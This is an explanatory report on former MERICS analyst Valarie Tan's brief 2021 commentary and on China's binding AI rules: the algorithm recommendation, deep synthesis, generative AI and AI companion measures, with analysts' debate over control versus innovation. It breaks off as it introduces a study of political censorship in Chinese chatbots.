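# Valarie Tan, MERICS and the assessment of China's AI regulations

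## Who is Valarie Tan, and what has Tan said about China's AI rules?

Valarie Tan is a former analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. Tan worked there in the early 2020s, while China was writing some of the world's first binding rules on artificial intelligence. Those rules come in three main sets. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose or rank what a user sees in a news feed, video app or online shop. Another covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes. The newest covers generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, China has no single AI law like the EU AI Act.

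Tan's only known writing on China's AI rules is one sentence in an article Tan wrote with a colleague in late 2021 about Beijing's campaign against its technology companies. The article is still worth reading closely because it places the algorithm rules within a larger argument about that campaign.

### Tan's work at MERICS

Most of Tan's work at MERICS concerned politics, history and Hong Kong. In July 2021 Tan, signing as "Analyst", reviewed a book for the institute's newsletter, MERICS's *Crackdown on tech firms + CCP centenary + Hong Kong National Security Law*. The book tells the Chinese Communist Party's history through ten people, one for each decade, and Tan praised it for putting individual lives ahead of the party apparatus. That November Tan went on the MERICS podcast to discuss Xi Jinping's Resolution on History, which set the party's official account of its past. Tan returned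 on 4 February 2022 to discuss the Beijing Winter Olympics, and an episode released on 13 May 2022 featured Tan and Eric Lai on Hong Kong's new chief executive. By May 2024 the institute's staff page, MERICS's *Valarie Tan*, gave Tan's title as "Former Analyst".

Other people at the institute did most of the work on technology. Rebecca Arcesati, Kai von Carnap and Antonia Hmaidi wrote many of the publications listed in MERICS's *Digital China*. Some entries there show no author, so they are easy to misattribute. One of these, *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector*, gives Brussee's view, not Tan's. The comment, dated 9 August 2022, is about the fine against Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing company.

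### The 2021 article

The relevant text is in *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, by von Carnap and Tan. The MERICS page is undated, but the article looks back over the twelve months after October 2020 and describes the Personal Information Protection Law, which China passed in August 2021, as issued "this year".

Von Carnap and Tan date Beijing's shift from tolerating its tech giants to confronting them to 24 October 2020. That day Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, told an audience of China's financial elite that their incompetence had left the country with an underdeveloped financial system. On the same day, fourteen ministries and agencies launched "Operation Cyber Sword", a campaign whose tasks ranged from live-stream shopping and online advertising to the illegal trade in animals and plants. None of the tasks concerned AI. Over the next year, von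 Carnap and Tan write, regulators fined hundreds of companies more than USD 3 billion in total and removed apps from the stores, and Ma disappeared from view for three months.

Von Carnap and Tan think the campaign was mostly not random, though it looked that way to companies, especially foreign ones, which could not tell which industry would be next. They say Beijing had spent several years setting up new regulators and passing new laws, the most important of which had taken effect only in the previous two years, and officials were now under pressure to try out their powers. In their view, the campaign looked erratic because many agencies were doing this at once.

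They cite two regulators as evidence. The State Administration for Market Regulation, set up only in 2018, took on over 3,000 unfair-competition cases in the first half of 2021 and imposed CNY 206 million in fines. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, found more than 100 apps in breach of the rules on personal data and ordered Didi's app offline. These numbers fit the claim that regulators were testing their powers, but the campaign was also uneven. The unfair-competition fines averaged less than CNY 70,000 a case, while most of the USD 3 billion came from a single antitrust penalty of roughly USD 2.8 billion, which the market regulator imposed on Alibaba in April 2021.

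On business effects, von Carnap and Tan cite a report that 80 percent of misleading advertisements leading to third-party pages had disappeared, and they describe layoffs in advertising sales, gaming and private tutoring. They write that further adjustments lie ahead, "not least because of the planned three year clean-up program for algorithms."

They do not explain the programme, but it is almost certainly the one that the CAC and eight other bodies set out in September 2021, in guidance that gave regulators about three years to build a system for supervising algorithms. The CAC had also published draft rules on recommendation algorithms the month before. So the authors knew that regulation of algorithms was coming, and they treated it as the next burden that the campaign would impose on companies. That view is reasonable, but it leaves out what algorithm rules might do for users, or for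 the party's control over what people read.

The article ends with Beijing's larger aims, which are to become technologically self-sufficient, steer the economy closely, and be recognized as a technology superpower. Von Carnap and Tan leave open what role private companies will have in these plans.

The current-affairs magazine The Diplomat published a somewhat different version, *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes* (2021). It is firmer in describing the regulation of big tech as merely the first result of a national plan for the next 30 years, and in calling a clean-up of unfair business practices "long overdue". The MERICS version, which names Tan, mentions the regulators' wish to deal with "regulatory problems" but does not endorse the clean-up. The magazine text is therefore weak evidence that Tan supports the crackdown.

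Later events fit the argument fairly well. Von Carnap and Tan had noted that the newest laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, had not yet played a big role. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi CNY 8 billion, which Brussee puts at over four percent of the company's annual revenue. By January 2023 Beijing was winding the campaign down, and Hmaidi, in MERICS's *End of tech crackdown + Covid policy + Diplomatic repackaging*, expected internet companies to thrive again under firmer state oversight. The oversight outlasted the campaign, which suggests that the campaign reflected a change in the institutions rather than a passing burst of anger at Jack Ma.

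The article contains nothing on deepfakes, generative AI or the EU AI Act, and no advice to Europe. Tan may have discussed these subjects in an interview or on a panel, but the article is not evidence of Tan's views on them.

### MERICS and its early position on AI rules

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013. The institute also takes government money for particular projects. The German research ministry paid for the series that includes *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025), and the German Federal Foreign Office supported a study of AI collaboration between Europe and China (MERICS, 2023). In that study, MERICS says that it accepts no funding intended to control its findings and that authors alone are responsible for the views in its publications. "The MERICS assessment" of Chinese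 AI rules is therefore, strictly, a set of assessments by a handful of analysts who may not agree.

MERICS has bad relations with Beijing. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and within hours China's foreign ministry announced sanctions against ten Europeans and four organisations, including MERICS. The ministry accused them of spreading lies about China and restricted their dealings with the country. Tan was working at MERICS within months of the sanctions, and possibly earlier. Readers may reasonably question whether a sanctioned institute can judge Chinese regulation on its merits, and the best test is what its analysts wrote afterwards.

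Arcesati was the institute's main author on AI governance. MERICS published Arcesati's report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives: AI ethics and governance in China* on 24 June 2021, two months before the CAC released its first draft rules on recommendation algorithms. At the time, AI governance in China still meant ethical principles more than binding rules. The report's title contrasts those principles with the incentives of the people who have to apply them.

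Arcesati assessed the binding rules in January 2022, in an item in the MERICS newsletter *China's dynamic zero strategy + Kazakhstan + Algorithm rules*. Arcesati argued that recommendation algorithms can influence what people think and do, and that Beijing clearly wanted to use the new rules for that purpose. Arcesati thought the rules revealed more about the party's growing control over society than the "much-hyped social credit system", China's set of schemes for rating the trustworthiness of companies and people. But Arcesati told EU regulators to watch closely, because China was ahead of them in experimenting, and thought they could borrow from its attempt to limit the harm that automated decisions do to consumers, workers and social cohesion.

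The comment, published less than a year after the sanctions, shows that Arcesati does not reject everything from Beijing. However, Arcesati was judging a text that had not yet taken effect, so the comment is evidence of the rules' purpose but not of how officials would apply them.

The same newsletter recommends the article by von Carnap and Tan as further reading on the algorithm rules. That link may be how Tan's name became associated with AI regulation. The advice to Europe that appears beside the link comes from Arcesati.

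### The regulator and its instruments

The CAC, which dates from 2014, leads on all three sets of rules. Unusually by European standards, it is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs. As well as regulating algorithms, data and security, it is China's chief internet censor.

In the Didi case, the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation on 2 July 2021, two days after the company listed its shares in the United States, and stopped Didi from registering new users. The ban lasted 18 months. When the CAC fined Didi, Brussee said it was the first time the regulator had acted forcefully to protect personal data, but judged that its real motive was national security. Brussee also noted that the CAC disclosed little about its reasons.

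The CAC has also said little about its main tool for supervising algorithms, the algorithm registry, in which providers of certain services must describe how their algorithms work. The registry's full details were not public, so the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, based much of its account on the online instruction manual. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2023), which covered the generative AI rules while they were still a draft, found that all three sets of rules require developers to file with the registry.

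None of the three is a law in the strict Chinese sense. Chinese legislation has a ranking:

- **Laws** come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or from its Standing Committee. The Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law are examples.
- **Administrative regulations** come from the State Council, China's cabinet.
- **Departmental rules** come from ministries and agencies such as the CAC. Their titles usually include the word "provisions" or "measures".

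China's AI rules are all departmental rules, which an agency can write and replace quickly without a vote in the legislature. However, a departmental rule can add to anyone's duties only if it has a basis in a law or a State Council decision, and the State Council caps the fines it can create. When courts review an official decision, they must apply laws and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules. The CAC could fine Didi CNY 8 billion because it relied on laws rather than departmental rules, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to five percent of a company's annual turnover.

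English translations tend to hide this ranking. One translation of the rules on recommendation algorithms is titled *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), which suggests that the State Council issued them. The Chinese title uses the word for "provisions", and the text is a joint order of the CAC, the market regulator and the ministries responsible for industry and public security.

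"Interim" in the title of the generative AI rules means that the authorities expect to revise the text, but the rules are just as binding in the meantime.

| Rules | First draft | Date of order | In force | Issuing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Recommendation Provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 3 |
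| Interim Measures (generative AI) | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 7 |

Some sources, including Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies*, date the first of these orders to 4 January 2022, the day the CAC posted the text on its website.

Tan and von Carnap could have covered little of this in 2021, when the algorithm rules were the only ones published even in draft and ChatGPT was a year away. The CAC has since continued to issue a new departmental rule for each new technology. On 10 April 2026, it and four other agencies issued provisional measures on AI services that imitate human companions. A University of Cologne blog describes these as the first national rules anywhere written specifically for such services.

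## What do China's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI require?

China's AI rules mostly bind companies that offer a service to the public, and several sets of rules can apply to the same company. A company with a talking chatbot must follow the rules on generative AI and deep synthesis, and may also have to file under the rules on recommendation algorithms. This section starts with the oldest rules because the later ones reuse their filing system and their test of who must file.

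### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC issued the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions jointly with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, give the full text in English. Article 2 covers online services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users, whether the algorithm generates, personalises or ranks content, filters search results or dispatches work, so the provisions apply to both news feeds and the software that sends couriers to restaurants.

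Article 17 gives users the right to switch off personalisation. A provider must either offer users a version that does not target their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to turn recommendations off. It must also let them choose or delete the tags it uses to profile them. By March 2022 the messaging app WeChat, the video app Douyin, the microblog Weibo and the shopping app Taobao had all added a switch to their settings. One Chinese writer tried the switches on Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and remarked in an essay that the apps had introduced the option quietly. The American think tank CSIS published a translation of the essay, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* (roughly, "Algorithmic recommendations can finally be turned off, and China's rules are a world first").

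Because of the "or" in Article 17, a company can comply by offering a feed that ignores who the user is but is still ranked by software. Article 11 also still applies to that feed, so providers must "vigorously present" information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on home pages, hot-search lists, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 6 adds a duty to spread "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content. Opting out of personalisation therefore does not remove the content that the party wants platforms to promote. Article 14 bars companies from manipulating search rankings or hot-search lists to influence public opinion.

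Other articles deal with commercial harms. Article 21 bars sellers from using a customer's habits and preferences to impose "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices or other terms. For example, a travel site may not charge a loyal customer more for a room because past bookings suggest that the customer will pay. The Provisions do not define "unreasonably", which probably leaves room for practices such as discounts for new customers. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The final text is weaker on discrimination in general than the 2021 draft because, as Toner and colleagues note, the CAC removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

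Article 20 protects people who get their work from an app. Platforms must safeguard workers' pay, rest and holidays, and must set up and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and calculate pay, working time and rewards. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) connects this article with public anger over dispatching algorithms that made delivery work dangerous. But Article 20 sets no maximum shift, minimum pay per order or minimum delivery time, so an inspector who thought a platform was giving couriers too little time would have to find the standard elsewhere.

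The penalties are uneven too. Under Article 31, a company that breaks the rules on the off switch, addiction or filing receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is trivial for a large platform, and the suspension would hurt much more. For breaches of the articles on approved content, couriers and prices, Article 32 only refers officials to other laws and rules, so the best-known social protections in the Provisions have no fine of their own.

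### One filing, from the app to the registry

A company that launches a short-video app with a personalised feed must file if the app meets the public-opinion test in Article 24, which covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions do not define these phrases, but CAC rules from 2018 on security assessments apply them to short video, forums, microblogs, chat groups and live streaming, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people. The video app therefore clearly qualifies. The test is about influence over the public, so an algorithm that unfairly rejects job applicants might fall outside it, however much it harms them.

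The company then goes through these steps:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, it reports its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm. It also submits a self-assessment report and the text that it proposes to make public (Article 24).
2. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the filing. If they are not, it refuses and explains why (Article 25).
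3. The company shows the number prominently in the app, with a link to the published information (Article 26).
4. If the filed details change, it updates them within ten working days.

The company must also carry out a security assessment (Article 27). Article 25 requires the CAC to check only whether the filing is complete, not to judge the algorithm. But under Article 33, the regulator can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false material and, in serious cases, fine the company.

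The CAC receives much more information than it publishes, as Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the registry's user manual. On one screen, the provider must name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model and give the source of each. The provider must also state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Another screen has a field for uploading the security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also mentions sections called "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but does not show them, so Sheehan and Du could not tell what companies have to enter there.

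The public gets much less. In August 2022 the CAC released the first 30 filings, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. Most were a single page with short answers under six headings. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list amounts to a formula:

(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula. Readers cannot use it to predict which topic will rank first unless they know how Weibo measures each quantity and over what period. The formula also has no term for intervention by staff, although Article 11 requires platforms to have a mechanism for it.

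The CAC would learn from the video app's filing what data went into the model and how the company rated its own security. It would probably not see the code. Sheehan and Du conclude that filing does not appear to give the government direct access to the algorithms, although some observers had assumed it did. An official also could not work out from the filing why a particular video reached a particular viewer. The CAC can ask for more, since Article 28 requires companies to supply data and technical help during inspections, but it may struggle to understand the answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

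Sheehan and Du still think the registry could be useful to the government. Before it existed, officials did not know what information they lacked, and now they have a rough overview on which to base further demands. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early internet controls, which looked clumsy at first but were tightened as the government learned. The comparison is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily test it while the self-assessments stay confidential.

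On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old algorithm registry with a single site for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The public can also search the site. The manual that Sheehan and Du studied was for the old registry, so the forms may now look different.

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national CAC, according to the latest official totals in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions that run on a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by about two-thirds in ten months, and registrations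 more than doubled. These totals exclude recommendation algorithms, so they can't be compared with the 30 filings of August 2022.

### Deepfakes and labels

The CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2023). They cover much more than deepfakes. Article 23, in the translation archived as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), includes question-and-answer dialogue, synthetic speech, music, image enhancement and virtual scenes as well as face-swapping. Many duties also apply to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology for someone else's service.

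An app that puts a chosen face into a film clip illustrates the main duties. Before users can publish anything through the app, the provider must verify their real identity, for example through a phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service (Article 9). When a user uploads someone else's face, the provider must prompt the user to notify that person and obtain their separate consent (Article 14). Article 14 does not require the provider to check that the person has consented. A dishonest user could still make the clip, but the authorities could probably find out who made it.

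Article 16 requires the provider to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything that users make with the service. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public, and lists face-swapping, voice imitation, realistic virtual scenes and text that simulates a human writer. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing, altering or hiding the mark or the label.

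Providers also have to review what users enter and what the service produces, keep records, and report illegal or "negative" content (Article 10). If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must act to dispel the rumour and inform the authorities (Article 11). Services that meet the public-opinion test have to file and undergo security assessments (Articles 19 and 20), and app stores must check that they have done so (Article 13). The provisions set no fines of their own, and Article 22 refers officials to other laws instead. Article 21 lets officials demand that a risky service stop registering users or updating information.

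In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued more detailed labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September. The rules distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which providers write into a file's metadata to record that the content is synthetic and who produced it. Platforms that distribute content must check for this metadata and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares the content synthetic, they must mark it as possibly generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but they detect traces of generation, they must mark it as suspected. A provider may supply a file without an explicit label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

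Officials enforce the labelling duty. In April 2026 the CAC found that the video editor CapCut (Jianying in Chinese), the Cat Box app and the Jimeng AI website had not labelled synthetic content properly, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). Local officials summoned the companies for interviews, issued warnings and ordered corrections. All three products belong to ByteDance, so the CAC was willing to act against one of the country's largest technology companies. The case is weak evidence of how well smaller providers comply.

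### Generative AI

The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them: the three that issued the deep synthesis provisions, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, China's planning agency), the education and science ministries, and the broadcasting regulator.

The most important limit on China's generative AI rules is that they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA provides in English, covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content, and exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank whose staff summarise documents with an in-house model is exempt, but it probably would not be if it put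 the same model into a chatbot for its customers. Article 22 counts companies that sell access through a programming interface as providers, so selling access this way does not by itself avoid the rules. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the training data's quality, truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, a softer duty than the one in the April 2023 draft. Article 8 requires clear instructions, training and spot checks when people label data by hand.

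The duties on output are stricter. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list, and bans content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. It also bans violent, obscene and false content, and requires measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age and other traits. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company cannot simply blame the user who typed the prompt. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter (Article 14). It must also restrict or cut off anyone using the service for illegal activity, and report that activity.

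Article 17 reuses the public-opinion test. Public services that meet it must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, in addition to the duties that apply to all public services. The article does not specify what the assessment must contain. During inspections, providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work (Article 19). Officials may learn more about a chatbot this way than from a registry filing alone.

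Under Article 21, regulators deal with violations first through existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws do not cover a violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the violation is serious.

### AI companions and the planned AI law

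The newest rules, the April 2026 measures on AI companions, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services are outside the scope if they do not involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article.

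Much of the text concerns users' dependence on the service. Providers may not manipulate users emotionally into harmful decisions, or cater to them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer (Article 8). They must make clear that the user is talking to a machine and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18). When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation (Article 19). If a provider detects a threat to a user's life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

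Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. Providers have to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. Identifying minors could be difficult without collecting more personal data about everyone, and the rules also restrict what providers do with such data. For instance, providers need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations (Article 16).

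A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds are much easier to apply than the public-opinion test. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where no other law sets a penalty, and can reach 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Latham & Watkins stress that the earlier rules still apply to these services. They also mention March 2026 measures that require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and, for some high-risk work, to obtain an expert review.

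China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, promised to speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, together with separate laws or rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. An NDRC spokesman had promised in July to accelerate the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Neither report gives a date for a draft. Wang's plan suggests a general law would sit above the specialised rules and leave many of them in place.

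## Do the rules put political control or innovation first?

The rules put political control first for services that can influence what the public reads, and growth first for most other uses of AI. Analysts mostly accept that the rules have both aims, but disagree about how much the leniency toward those other uses matters and how long it will last.

### The case for control

In *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* (China Observers, 2023), Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at MERICS, wrote that Beijing treats information as a public good, with the party deciding what serves the public, and sorts online content into three types. Illegal information includes sexually explicit material, falsehoods and anything that harms national security, and people who spread it can face criminal charges. Negative information is vulgar, sensational or contrary to social mores. Ordinary users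 can usually post it without trouble, but platforms and professional creators can lose their licences if they fail to "resist" it. Positive information makes the party look good, shows off Chinese culture or teaches taste and responsibility, and platforms must promote it.

Deleting posts can suppress the first two types but cannot spread the third. If a censor removes a post about a protest, the reader may well turn to celebrity gossip instead of a speech by Xi. A recommendation algorithm can put the speech next in the feed, which is why the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions not only ban some content but also oblige platforms to push approved content.

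Brussee compares the division of responsibility to a matryoshka doll, with app stores answering for apps, apps for the content they host, and moderators for what people post in their group chats. Regulators judge platforms by results, so companies tend to delete too much. Companies also have to guess what to delete, because harmless content can suddenly become sensitive. Pictures of celebrating football fans are normally fine, but pictures of maskless crowds in Qatar added to anger at China's Covid lockdowns.

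Chatbots are harder to control than platforms, which rank or delete posts that people have already written. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the company has to stop a forbidden one before the user reads it. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that the start-up Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that companies including the security firm 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

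The rules also serve purposes other than control. Brussee mentions protections for minors and elderly people, and the Carnegie Endowment called information control "a central goal" of all three sets of rules but also stressed their benefits for workers and consumers.

### From the draft to the final text

The generative AI rules changed a lot in three months, which is the best evidence that innovation counts. The CAC published the draft alone in April 2023, and DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives it in English. Seven agencies issued the final text in July. The table compares the draft with the final version in AGORA.

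| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Liability | Provider answers as producer of the content (Art. 5) | Provider still answers as producer, "in accordance with law" (Art. 9) |
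| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services (Art. 2) | Public services only, with an express exemption for other work (Art. 2) |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that meet the public-opinion test (Art. 17) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, retrain with no fixed deadline, and report it (Art. 14) |
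| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent (Art. 20) | No separate fine (Art. 21) |

The changes on accuracy and training data matter most to developers. No company can guarantee that billions of items of training data are true, but it can show that it took measures to improve them. The change in scope is also large, though it may be partly a clarification. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean development and use to serve the public.

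Liability changed much less, and the substance of the political clause did not change. The final text drops a ban on content that may upset "economic order or social order", but adds one on content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also binds both users and providers.

The final text no longer requires users to give their real identity, an apparent concession that was probably minor. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, inferred from this that people could now technically use these services anonymously. But the deep synthesis provisions already required identity checks for many services. In 2025 Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found that Chinese chatbots commonly asked for a code sent to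 a mobile phone. Many accepted only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity cards.

So the agencies relaxed duties that were expensive or impossible for developers, and kept the ones that protect the party.

Rebecca Arcesati explained the retreat in MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* (August 2023). The CAC had rarely regulated a technology in which China was competing so directly with the United States, and its security-first approach conflicted with Beijing's ambitions for the industry. American export controls had made advanced chips harder to get since October 2022, and Chinese experts were asking for major revisions. The resulting rules were among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, similarly told AFP that many of the strictest controls had given way to the promotion of development (Teng 2023).

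The MERICS comment also explains the scope of the exemption. Beijing wants AI in the "real economy" of factories, hospitals and railways, and a model that detects faults in freight wagons has no influence on public opinion. But companies offering chatbots to the public would have to solve what the comment calls the "political alignment problem" of keeping output that breaks the party's information controls to a minimum. Before the rules took effect, Arcesati did not expect them to kill innovation, and that forecast has held up well.

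### Support for industry, or a hammer in reserve

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang goes further in arguing that the rules put innovation first. She argues that the Interim Measures and several local AI laws give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to investors, courts and officials that the leadership wants AI to grow. Investors needed that signal because the earlier crackdown had wiped out more than USD 1 trillion of the market value of Chinese technology companies.

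Besides the changes to the draft, Zhang cites what happened after the rules took effect. Eleven companies received approval for their services within about two weeks, and by January 2024 more than 40 models and related applications had been approved. Lawyers and legal scholars interviewed in Hong Kong in December 2023 said that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a company liable for an infringement. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to an image that a user had made with an AI image generator, and the judge later said that such recognition would encourage people to use AI creatively.

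The quick approvals are good evidence that the CAC was not using its filing system to hold back large companies. The court ruling is weaker evidence, because it applied copyright law and not the AI rules. Zhang's claim about weak protection has also become dated. The 2026 rules on AI companions impose detailed duties to vulnerable users, backed by fines, and officials have since acted against ByteDance over missing labels.

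Emmie Hine, an AI governance researcher writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, is less impressed by the balance, calling it "shaky" because the rules are reactive and enforcement is lax. Hine gives persuasive examples of reactive rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed an exposé about delivery workers in danger on the roads, the work on deep synthesis followed a viral face-swapping video in 2019, and the draft on generative AI followed ChatGPT. Hine offers little evidence of lax enforcement beyond the unofficial easing of licensing, which Zhang also cites.

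Zhang takes that easing as a sign of support. Hine thinks companies should take little comfort from it, because Beijing can leave a rule unused for years and then use it as a "hammer". Hine's precedent is the 2008 antitrust law, which regulators used against technology companies in 2020. Hine calls that law "previously unenforced", which is probably too strong. Zhang describes enforcement against technology firms before 2020 as minimal and lenient, which still supports Hine's argument.

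The two are closer than they first appear. Zhang admits that measures labelled "interim" are a weak commitment, so the signal to investors loses value over time. Past swings in policy also give investors reason for caution. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: light regulation, the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, looser rules while China tried to catch up, and an uncertain period that began with the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. It attributes the swings mainly to Beijing's confidence in its technology and to the state of the economy. Strong technology and a weak economy now push policy in different directions, so the next change is hard to predict.

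Hine's word "lax" may suit the duties that protect consumers and workers, where there is little public record of penalties, but it does not suit political content. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie finding that CAC teams auditing language models focused strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions.

In a 2022 article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Micah Musser warned against reading everything the CAC does as an attempt to gain power. Musser pointed out that many fields on the algorithm registry's filing forms were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters, far too little to reveal how a commercial algorithm works, although news organisations had speculated that the registry forced companies to hand over source code or business secrets. Musser suggested that the rules might serve other purposes, such as telling nervous companies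 what the government disliked or showing the public that it was listening. The wording might be vague because regulators knew they lacked technical expertise and wanted room to pursue only the clearest abuses.

The forms are solid evidence against the source-code theory, and Sheehan and Du reached the same view from the registry's manual. Musser's account of the regulators' motives is more speculative. It doesn't really contradict Hine, because officials who chose vague wording out of ignorance can still use it against companies later, and Musser accepts that vague laws invite abuse and raise compliance costs. Musser's article also predates the rules on chatbots, where the political demands are much plainer than on a filing form.

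### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu measured how those demands might affect users by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models. The four Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu asked nearly all the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

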